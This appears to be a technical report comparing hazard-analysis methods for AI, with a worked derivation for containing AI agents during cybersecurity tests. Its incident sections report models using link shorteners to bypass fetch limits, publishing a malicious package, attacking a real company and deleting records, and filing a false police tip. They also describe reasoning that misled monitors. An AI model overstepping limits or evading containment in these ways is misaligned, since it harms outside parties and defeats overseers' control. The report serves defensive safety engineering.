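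In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) try to make the list of hazards complete through the structure of their tool. They use STPA, in which an analyst lists everything that controls part of a system, the actions each of these can take, and four ways each action could be unsafe. The tool creates a slot for every combination, and a language model has to fill it with a hazard or explain why none applies. They call this "completeness by construction".

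The tool gives the language model a slot for each case, which prevents it from skipping one. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the slots come from a list of controllers and actions that the model writes freely at the start. If the model omits a controller, the finished table has no slots for it and still looks full.

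## Fault trees, STPA and safety cases compared

KAOS is one of several ways to reason backward from an unacceptable outcome. Engineers in nuclear power and many other fields draw fault trees, and Tetteh and colleagues' tool follows STPA. Some frontier AI developers have adopted safety cases, and one forum post recommends an informal version of backward reasoning to AI safety researchers.

### Fault trees

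At the root of a fault tree is the unwanted outcome, which engineers call the *top event*. They ask what would bring it about and connect the answers to the top event with a logic gate. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. They break down each cause in the same way until they reach basic events, such as a pump failure. A very small tree for the mine might be

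MineFloods = PowerCut ∨ (MainPumpFails ∧ EmergencyPumpFails)

To prevent the flood, engineers have to rule out the power cut and at least one of the pump failures. If they know how likely the basic events are, they can also calculate the probability of the flood, much as Cailliau does with obstacles.

A fault tree shows what can go wrong but not who was supposed to prevent it. An obstacle tree looks similar, but its root is the negation of a goal, and that goal belongs to a graph with the responsible parties at the bottom.

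Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree for AI. In their top event, an AI much more intelligent than humans causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

- An AI that keeps improving itself can become superintelligent.
- People build an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
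- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum connect parts of the tree to possible interventions, such as review boards for risky research.

The tree gets vaguer further down. Several branches are labelled "other" and cover, for example, ways of building the AI that nobody has described yet. These branches serve the same purpose as the residual obstacle O*, which stands for "anything else".

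Two gates in Barrett and Baum's fault tree are labelled "AND/OR?". One has this label because they don't know whether making the AI's goals safe would require measures both before and during its self-improvement, or whether either set of measures would be enough. Suppose that each set fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. If either set is enough, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.01. If both sets are needed, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, and the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The choice of gate changes the risk by a factor of 19 in this example. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because many are highly uncertain, but even perfect probabilities for the basic events wouldn't be enough to calculate the risk without the right gates.

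Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against using fault trees. They argue that a fault tree traces an outcome to failures of individual parts and assumes a clear triggering event, whereas people might lose control of AI gradually while every part works. Engineers usually use fault trees this way, but the notation doesn't require it. An analyst could easily add "the air conditioning speeds up the engine" to a tree for the automatic handbrake, but the method doesn't prompt anyone to think of it.

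### Disrupting a story of failure

The forum post *Defusing AGI Danger* (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence) recommends a much simpler procedure. Suppose a bomb is about to explode. Someone who works backward from "nobody gets hurt" might decide to defuse it, realise they don't know how, and end up looking for a class on bomb disposal. The post suggests asking why the explosion would hurt people. The timer reaches zero, current flows into the explosive, bits of metal fly out, and people are standing nearby with nothing in between. Preventing any one of these is enough, and moving the people away is easier than defusing the bomb.

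The author then applies this to AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will pursue large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with what people want, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. The author picks the two steps about goals because they seem easiest to break, and expands them into six research questions, such as how to keep an AI's goals from growing in scope.

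A story of this kind corresponds to a single combination of events in a fault tree. Breaking one step blocks only that combination, and another may still lead to the same outcome. The post's author acknowledges this, comparing it to checking ten lines of a thousand-line program and finding no bug. Breaking the story also achieves nothing if the story is wrong about where the danger comes from. One commenter, who thinks disaster is the likely default, would put most effort into working out how AI could go well and less into disrupting stories of failure. KAOS users do both. Still, the post's procedure is quick, and it works before there is any design to analyse.

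### How STPA works

STPA is based on Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents are failures of control, in which people and devices don't keep a system within safe limits. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain the method for engineers who want to use it on real systems. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the *losses*, which is STPA's name for unacceptable outcomes, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They invert each hazard into a *constraint*.
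2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Commands go down and feedback comes up.
3. They look for *unsafe control actions*. For each command, they ask whether there would be a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or not long enough.
4. They write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect.

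*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, counts deriving the safety requirements as a fifth step.

Inverting a hazard is the same step as getting from U to Avoid [U], but a hazard is not yet the unacceptable outcome. If H is the hazard, E the worst-case conditions and L the loss, then

H ∧ E ⇒ L

The analysts can't control E, which may include an attacker or bad weather, so they aim for □ ¬H. This prevents the loss only if they do the same for every hazard that could lead to it:

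L ⇒ H1 ∨ … ∨ Hn

STPA doesn't require anyone to prove this.

STPA's main strength is the control structure. Every controller has a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls, and many loss scenarios start with a false belief. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes that the method can help anticipate. STPA would give an analyst a fair chance of finding the handbrake problem, because the engine-speed signal is the controller's feedback and the analyst has to ask when it might be misleading.

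Analysts can even apply the method to their own tools. Tetteh and colleagues did this, and the hazards they identified included emailing a report that still had validation errors.

### STPA studies of frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applied STPA's four steps to a language model that runs experiments inside an AI company and might send confidential code to outsiders. The scenario comes from a published safety case sketch. Mylius listed six losses and traced one, the loss of intellectual property, through one of 18 hazards.

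Mylius identifies problems that tests of the model alone would not have revealed. In one unsafe control action, the team in charge shuts the model down too late. Mylius traces this to security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist it, and to a conflict between fast progress and security rules. Another command resets the model's memory, but nothing in the set-up confirms that a reset has worked.

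Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The study doesn't test this directly, because nobody analysed the same set-up without STPA, and the sketch of the safety case wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have led to similar results. The analysis also leaves out everything before deployment. As an example of the effort involved, Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months. Doing the same analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

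*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts to help analysts write loss scenarios. (STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, and this is a different Barrett from the one who drew the fault tree.) The table lists ways that features of AI could make each part of a simple control loop fail, when people operate a system that contains an AI. For example, the people may overestimate what the AI can do, or they may not notice that it behaves differently in new surroundings. Many of the rows applied to the paper's test case, an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents search chats for bomb threats.

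This shows that the people who wrote the table can use it, but not that it helps others find more hazards. Barrett and colleagues call it a starting point. It covers only a system in operation and leaves out groups of AI agents, AIs that modify their own training, and malicious people. They leave open whether the approach would work for an AI more capable than humans. If such an AI were impossible to control, nobody could draw a control structure that works. They suggest that even that failure would be useful, because designers would then know not to build the system.

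Carlucci and colleagues studied an AI coding agent at an imaginary frontier developer, which they put together from real developers' public documents. They named eight hazards and inverted each of them:

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The agent has permissions that its task doesn't require | It has only the permissions that its current task requires |
| The agent's work enters the codebase without an effective independent check | Someone or something independent verifies the work first |
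| Only automated programs filter monitoring data before people see it | People can see critical data that no program has filtered |
| Safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Safeguards match or exceed them at all times |
| The agent works on a problem outside the range in which the developer has validated it | Nobody gives it such a problem, and the range has explicit limits |
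| The agent acts faster than oversight can detect and intervene | Oversight is fast enough for any action that affects safety |
| The system under evaluation influences the criteria, monitoring tools or training data | People establish and maintain these independently of the system |
| Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | The deployment never creates such dependencies |

Every hazard also has one constraint for detecting it and returning to a safe state, and another for recovering after a loss, for a total of 24 constraints. KAOS similarly distinguishes preventing an obstacle from restoring a goal after it fails.

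Inverting the hazards is quick, but most of the results are still goals rather than requirements. Nobody can take responsibility for meeting the safeguards constraint as written, because no party can directly observe a model's "actual capabilities". The speed constraint, as originally worded, requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's velocity, which compares a time with a rate. Engineers would need to replace it with something like "oversight can stop any such action before it takes effect". In the public documents, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, so human review alone could not meet this requirement for actions that take effect sooner.

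For the later steps, the researchers modelled three controllers (the safety team, the engineers and the agent itself) and had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios. They checked these and condensed them into 35 types. Like Mylius, they found that a shutdown command may come too late because approval takes time or the alert is slow to arrive.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In one, they searched the public documents for gaps. They found that the documents name someone who can approve a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but no one who can pause or restrict it. In KAOS terms, this is a leaf goal without a responsible party. The other method, which looks at how ordinary work varies from day to day, suggested that safeguards could weaken together without any of them failing, as exceptions to the rules accumulate and reviewers have more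 code to read.

The researchers describe the study as exploratory and expect that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. Because the necessary data isn't public, they haven't confirmed that any of the eight hazards occurs at a real company, and they don't rank them. Their choice of losses is a more serious limitation for anyone worried about catastrophes. All six are losses to the developer, such as lost revenue or lost control of its codebase. The researchers treat deaths as a loss at the level of society, above the developer, and leave them out of the analysis.

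### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry has used safety cases formally since 1965. Engineers often draw them as a tree in *goal structuring notation*, with the main claim at the top, more specific claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The tree looks much like a KAOS goal graph, but each "goal" is a claim to justify.

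*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for making a safety case for advanced AI. Developers describe the system of models, software and people they want to deploy, specify unacceptable outcomes, and justify their assumptions about the deployment setting. They then divide the system into subsystems, assess the risk from each one alone, and finally assess the risk from their interactions.

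The step "specify unacceptable outcomes" replaces the claim that the AI won't cause a catastrophe with more specific claims, such as that all model weights stay on the company's servers. This is an AND-refinement, though the proposal doesn't call it that, and the proposal has no method for checking that the specific claims are complete. It offers a usable definition of "causes", under which an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement.

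Developers can then argue that their AI is incapable of causing the outcomes, that control measures prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. For control measures, Clymer and colleagues suggest a calculation. Suppose that a developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempting a catastrophe. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI can try again. The probability that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is

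s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c)

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the developer catches one in ten, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is about 1%, ten times the risk of a single attempt. The formula treats the attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that an AI may learn from attempts that go unnoticed, so they suggest giving it some practice before measuring s.

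These measurements depend on a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so developers have to argue that theirs is good enough compared with real attackers and with the AI itself. This is more achievable than domain-completeness, but the argument is least convincing where the stakes are highest, when the AI is better than the red team at finding strategies.

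The UK AI Security Institute has since published sketches and templates that build on this proposal, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. Some specialists in older kinds of safety engineering are critical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that most safety cases for AI justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They want the safety argument to start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. They also criticise a template that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

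Feakins and colleagues' own example also has a gap. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the argument below it covers only two hazards: an AI that hides its real goals, and an AI that can help people make weapons of mass destruction. They intend the example as an illustration, but in a real safety case, a tidy diagram could easily keep readers from noticing that a hazard is missing.

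### One hazard, two methods

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals what the appointment is for.

Obstacle analysis starts from the goal that this never happens. For every email e and recipient r:

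Sent(e, r) ⇒ ¬PrivateDetail(e, r)

PrivateDetail(e, r) means that e contains something private that r shouldn't learn. The engineers ask what must happen before such a detail can get into an email, and write down that the agent must have read it:

PrivateDetail(e, r) ⇒ AgentHasRead(e, r)

AgentHasRead(e, r) means the agent has read this detail. The engineers can block this milestone by having ordinary software show the agent only "busy from 12 to 1" for any event that the recipient isn't attending. This requirement is testable, but it has its own obstacles. The calendar may list the wrong attendees, or the user may mention the appointment to the agent in chat. The agent might also guess the reason from a regular gap in the calendar, so the domain property is false.

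In STPA, the user controls the agent, and the agent controls the calendar and sends the emails. The analyst goes through the control actions:

| Control action | Controller doesn't take it | Controller takes it | Wrong time or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent emails the attendees | They don't know that the meeting has moved | The email contains a private detail | The email goes out before the calendar accepts the change |
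| User approves the change | The clash remains | The user hasn't seen the email | The agent has already sent the email |

(Duration doesn't matter here, because neither action goes on for any length of time.)

The most useful entry in the table is the case where the user approves without having seen the email. In the published example, the agent asks only whether to move the meeting. The obstacle analysis missed this case because the user had no leaf goal that could fail. The table also includes the opposite problem, where the agent tells the attendees nothing. The engineers would have needed a separate Achieve goal to find that problem with obstacle analysis.

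The table, however, doesn't help the analyst judge whether its entries are enough. In obstacle analysis, the engineers had to write down that the agent can reveal only what it has read, and someone could then object that it might guess. An experienced analyst could probably find all these problems with either method, but each makes different questions hard to skip.

### Choosing and combining methods

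Doshi and colleagues show that STPA and formal methods can work together. They used a shortened STPA, without a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions, to derive two requirements for an agent that reschedules meetings. Its emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and it must promptly tell the other attendees about every change. They turned these requirements into precise rules about where data may go and in what order the agent may act, then tested the rules with Alloy, a program that checks every course of events up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the rules were absent but none when they were applied, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules. The result applies to a model of the agent and assumes that the labels marking data as private are correct. They had not yet built the software to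 enforce the rules on a running agent.

For most AI deployments, STPA seems the best starting point. It requires no formal logic, and its control structure identifies the responsible parties and the feedback that KAOS users need to refine goals. The formal part of obstacle analysis takes more work, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few constraints that must never be violated. Fault trees are most useful for well-understood equipment with known failure rates, such as a shutdown system with a backup. Before there is a design, a team can still look for the weakest step in a failure scenario, but blocking one scenario doesn't show that the system is safe.

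A safety case can combine the results. Mylius describes how to build one from an STPA, with claims about losses at the top, then hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and evidence at the bottom. When the system changes, the developer can see which claims to revise. Before anyone writes the safety case, someone who didn't draw the control structure should check it for missing controllers, since the safety case would leave them out too.

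## A worked derivation for an AI agent under test

So far, this report has used Avoid [OutsideChangeDuringTest] only for small examples. Several AI agents violated goals of this kind during 2026, and Anthropic published enough about the incidents to support a full derivation. The derivation below is illustrative, and its deadlines are invented.

### The incidents

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had the job of making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. The tip ended up as spam, and the police first heard of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

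Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool, which downloads web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

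Some cybersecurity tests went much worse. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left access open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

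In a similar incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### Stating the goal

The earlier wording of the outcome, "changes a computer system outside the test environment", turns out to be too narrow. An agent that gets around a paywall may change nothing, but few people would accept it. The unacceptable outcome is therefore "an AI agent under test acts on a real outside party", and three terms need definitions:

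- An *outside party* is a person or organisation that has not agreed to take part in the test.
- The agent *acts on* a party if it submits something to the party's systems, runs or changes something there, or reaches data that the party restricts. Downloading a public page doesn't count.
- A test is *running* until the agent and everything it started have stopped. Otherwise the agent could leave a program behind that acts after the official end.

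The exception for public pages is debatable. It leaves room for tests on the live web, but someone then has to tell a harmless download from an action. For every outside party p, the goal reads:

TestRunning ∧ Outside(p) ⇒ ¬ActsOn(p)

As before, an Achieve goal has to accompany it:

TestStarted ⇒ ◊≤48 h ResultReady

The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so two days should be enough.

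### Two ways to meet it

The agent can act on someone only if there is a route to them:

ActsOn(p) ⇒ Route(p)

If "route" means a network connection, this domain property is false. The agent could persuade a tester to send an email, or write a program that a tester later runs on an office computer. Route(p) therefore has to cover every way the agent's output can reach p's systems, including through people. This definition makes the property hard to dispute, but it also makes it more difficult to remove every route.

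The first refinement blocks this milestone:

TestRunning ∧ Outside(p) ⇒ ¬Route(p)

This subgoal and the domain property together entail the Avoid goal. An agent that needs web pages gets recorded copies, including copies of any forms it might fill in.

The second refinement keeps a route open but puts a check on it. For every request r from the agent to the outside, including anything it asks a person to pass on:

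Sent(r) ⇒ Approved(r)

Approved(r) ⇒ ¬Acts(r)

Acts(r) means that r acts on an outside party. The proof also needs the domain property that acting on someone always involves sending at least one such request:

Outside(p) ∧ ActsOn(p) ⇒ ∃ r: Sent(r) ∧ Acts(r)

If the agent acted on an outside party, it must have sent a request to do so, and someone must have approved that request. This contradicts the premise that approved requests never act on outside parties. The argument's weak point is that the agent could spread an action over several requests that each look harmless, so whoever approves a request also needs to see the earlier ones.

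Approval also takes time. Suppose an agent takes one action every 5 seconds, or 7,200 in a ten-hour run, and every tenth action is a request to the outside. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request would need six hours for a single run. Teams repeat cybersecurity tests thousands of times, so in practice they would approve most requests in advance, through a list of permitted addresses (an *allow-list*).

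This makes the first refinement the better default. Approval is for tests that cannot do without live websites. The leaf goals are:

| Leaf goal | Responsible party | Kind | Which proof uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry no traffic out of the test environment, except to the model's API | Network | Requirement | No route |
| Keep the agent, and everything it starts, inside the test environment | Test software | Requirement | No route |
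| Hold each outgoing request until a person or the allow-list has approved it | Test software | Requirement | Approval |
| Approve only requests that act on no outside party | Staff | Assumption | Approval |
| Pass on nothing from the agent without approval, and nothing at all in a test with no route | Staff | Assumption | Both |
| Act only on systems within the stated scope | Model | Treated as an assumption | Neither |

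The test software uses the API to send text to the model and get its replies, so a test can't run without it.

The network's leaf goal is a requirement only if the developer runs the network. In the four incidents, an outside partner had built the environment, so the same goal was an assumption for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on this single layer of defence.

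Neither proof uses the model's leaf goal, but it is worth keeping because every other row can fail.

### Looking for obstacles

For the network, the negated leaf goal is that traffic gets out during a test. Blocking traffic requires the right rules on every machine for the whole run, so one obstacle is that the network is already open when the run starts, as in the four incidents. The non-persistence pattern adds a second obstacle, in which the network is closed at first and someone opens it later. This could easily happen during routine maintenance in a 34-hour run.

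The test software can fail even when every setting is correct, because the agent may find a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. The company has since had its strongest models attack its containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the models' findings.

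In the approval refinement, the heuristic about out-of-date information applies to the allow-list. A website that was harmless when staff approved it may since have added a form or changed owners. Short links pose a related problem, because the software checks one address and the agent ends up at another.

One obstacle to the model's leaf goal, found with the heuristics for wrong beliefs, is that the model might mistake a real site for a simulated one. The incidents include several versions of this. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it had a replica of the entire internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target because the name matched and the network could reach it. The obstacle therefore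 has to cover wrong beliefs about what is permitted as well as about what is real.

Even this is too narrow, because resolving only the confusion would have left much of the problem in place. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

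The last obstacle to the model's goal comes from the task itself. If the target is offline or the puzzle has no solution, an agent that has learned to persist will look for a target or a solution elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

This set of obstacles is not domain-complete, because nobody can list every flaw in a sandbox or every reason a model might leave its scope. The residual obstacle O*, "traffic gets out in some other way", therefore stays on the list.

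### From obstacles to requirements

The test software can easily prevent a run from starting with an open network. It can send a probe to an outside receiver and block the run if the probe arrives.

A route that opens later and O* both need a countermeasure that works whatever the cause. Strong mitigation fits because there is a higher goal to protect, which is that the agent should act on nobody even if the goal of having no route fails. A separate gateway can drop any traffic to an address outside the test and end the run. It has to be outside the sandbox, or an escaping agent would bypass it. It also needs its own settings, because one wrong line in a shared configuration file would open both the network and the gateway.

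The gateway creates new goals that have their own obstacles. If it only sends an alert, staff may see the alert late, so responsibility for ending the run should move from staff to the software, which should inform them afterwards.

A second new obstacle is that a monitor may accept the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that review a run afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. The resolution is a goal substitution in which the gateway ends a run based on where its traffic is going, without having to judge whether the traffic does harm.

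The model's leaf goal also needs a substitute, because a model can't reliably observe whether a system is simulated, but it can compare an address with a list in its prompt. Anthropic now recommends stating the permitted targets and phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). A configuration mistake can make a claim false, which gives the model a reason to doubt what else it has been told, but an instruction still applies after such a mistake.

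| Obstacle | Strategy | Requirement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is open at the start | Prevention | The test software starts a run only if a probe has just failed to get out | Testers open each known kind of route in turn, and no run starts |
| A route opens during the run, for whatever reason | Strong mitigation | The gateway drops all traffic to addresses outside the test and ends the run within 5 seconds | With the network open on purpose, a scripted agent calls outside addresses at random moments. Nothing arrives, and each run ends in time |
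| The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox | Reduction | No new version of the sandbox goes into use until a strong model has spent 24 hours trying to escape it | No attempt gets past the first sandbox into a second one around it |
| Staff see an alert late | Change of responsible party | The gateway ends the run without waiting for a person | The run ends in time with nobody on duty |
| A monitor believes the agent | Goal substitution | The gateway's decision depends only on addresses and traffic | The decision stays the same when the agent's text insists that everything is simulated |
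| The agent takes a real site for a simulated one | Changing the domain | Every fictional target has a name ending in .test, which no real website can have | A script finds no other target names in the test files |
| The allow-list is out of date | Goal substitution | The software checks the final address after every redirect and ignores entries older than seven days | A redirect to an unlisted address fails, and so does a request that relies on an eight-day-old entry |
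| The agent can't finish or stop | Prevention | Each test has a stored solution that works and a stop command | The stored solution succeeds in the closed environment, and the stop command ends the run |

Some rows are stronger than others. The .test names prevent an agent from confusing a target with a real company of the same name, but they don't stop it from going to PyPI. The 24-hour attack on the sandbox will miss flaws that the attacking model can't find. The seven-day limit doesn't help if a website changes on the second day. Software that allows only plain downloads wouldn't fully solve this either, since a plain download request can run a command on a badly built server. The approval refinement remains the weaker one even with resolutions for its obstacles.

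The table has no pass condition for the model's own leaf goal because testers first have to decide how many runs are enough. They can treat one gateway failure as a bug, but a model may behave well in 20 runs and badly in the next. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a reduction, but it is nowhere near enough without the other layers.

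### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only had programs review a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it reported a new program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests off the internet by default, verify this before every evaluation, have a model try to break out of the sandbox, and confirm that each task has a solution.

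Most of the table's requirements have a counterpart here. One difference is that the monitors recommended for outside testers read the model's thinking as well as its actions and network activity. This is a useful extra alarm because the reasoning may reveal a plan before any traffic leaves, but letting reassuring reasoning overrule the network data would be a mistake. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the three incidents it has analysed in depth.

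Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for internal evaluations. In the derivation's terms, the company switched to the refinement with no route. The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Its earlier set-up deliberately included a route, so the first refinement was never available, and the alternative would have been to require approval for each outgoing action.

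OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal use and public release. For research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

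### What a 35-second halt can achieve

A deadline of 35 seconds is a good requirement because anyone with a stopwatch can test it. But the clock starts with the order, and before anyone gives an order, someone or something has to notice the problem. If D is the delay until the order, H the delay from the order to the halt, and the agent again acts every 5 seconds, the number of further actions is

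(D + H) / 5

with both delays in seconds.

| Delay until the order | Delay from order to halt | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 seconds | 7 |
| 1 minute | 35 seconds | 19 |
| 10 minutes | 35 seconds | 127 |
| 10 minutes | 5 seconds | 121 |

If noticing takes ten minutes, cutting the halt from 35 seconds to 5 prevents 6 actions, while cutting the time to notice to one minute prevents 108. If nobody notices until a ten-hour run is over, the agent may have taken up to 7,200 actions, and the speed of the halt makes no difference. OpenAI's automatic stop on internet contact therefore probably matters more than the 35-second halt time, if the monitoring detects the contact quickly.

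These figures are for one agent. A job with a thousand agents working at the same rate could take 7,000 actions in 35 seconds.

The false tip is an even harder case, because halting the agent one second after it submitted the form would already have been too late. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, says that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. When a single action is enough to cause the outcome, a fast halt only limits what happens next, so the action must be blocked beforehand to satisfy the Avoid goal.

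### What the argument still assumes

Even if the system meets every requirement, the proof depends on assumptions that the test software can't enforce. One is that the API, the only outside connection the network and gateway allow, doesn't give the agent access to the web. Some APIs can search the web on a model's behalf. If the team forgets to turn this off, the agent can reach the web through traffic that the gateway can't distinguish from ordinary API calls. A probe that looks only for direct connections wouldn't find this route either.

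Staff also have to keep the agent's output inside the test environment. This may be the least reliable assumption in a company where people use AI agents for their daily work, because someone may want to use a program that the agent wrote during a test. When an outside organisation runs the test, the developer also has to trust that organisation's network. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its list of practices. This commitment makes the assumption more likely to hold, but the developer is still relying on an assumption unless it can check the environment itself.

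A closed test protects everyone outside it, but it may fall short on the Achieve goal by revealing less about how the agent behaves on the real internet. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. This limitation is the best argument for keeping the approval refinement for a few tests, despite its weaknesses.

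The derivation also benefited greatly from hindsight, though engineers would probably have found some of its obstacles without it. An open network is the negation of the network's leaf goal, and late alerts and outdated lists are on the list of heuristics that van Lamsweerde and Letier published in 2000. The monitor being misled by the agent's reasoning would have been harder to anticipate, because someone would first have had to know that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor in this way. Anthropic writes that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

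Hindsight helped most with choosing the outcome to start from. In April 2026, months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, its security team started a company-wide effort to harden its defences. The company later wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A team that starts from "an intruder gets into our systems" can work backward carefully and still never consider the settings of a partner's network.

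## What makes a requirement on a trained model testable

In the derivation, every requirement on ordinary software had a pass condition, but the model's own leaf goal, "act only on systems within the stated scope", had none. The developer treats this goal as an assumption but still needs evidence that it holds. A requirement on a trained model is *testable* if it has four parts:

| Part | Example for the model's leaf goal |
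|---|---|
| An observable quantity | The share of runs in which the model sends any request to an address outside the list in its prompt |
| Stated conditions | Cybersecurity exercises in a closed environment, half of them with no solution within scope |
| A pass threshold | Fewer than 1 run in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| A test whose result bears on the goal | A model that leaves its scope in real use would probably also do so in these exercises |

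The team can choose the quantity, the conditions and the threshold, but it can be wrong about whether the result bears on the goal. For example, if every exercise had a solution within scope, a model that goes out of scope only when it gets stuck would pass every time, and its perfect score would be no evidence of how it behaves when stuck.

One way to check a test is to give it to a model that should fail. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* includes trials with *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If a model organism passes, the team needs a better test, but a failure shows only that the test catches the kind of misbehaviour the researchers thought of.

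### Ability, tendency and safeguards

"The model doesn't break into company networks" could be a claim about what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well the safeguards around it work, and each of these claims needs its own test.

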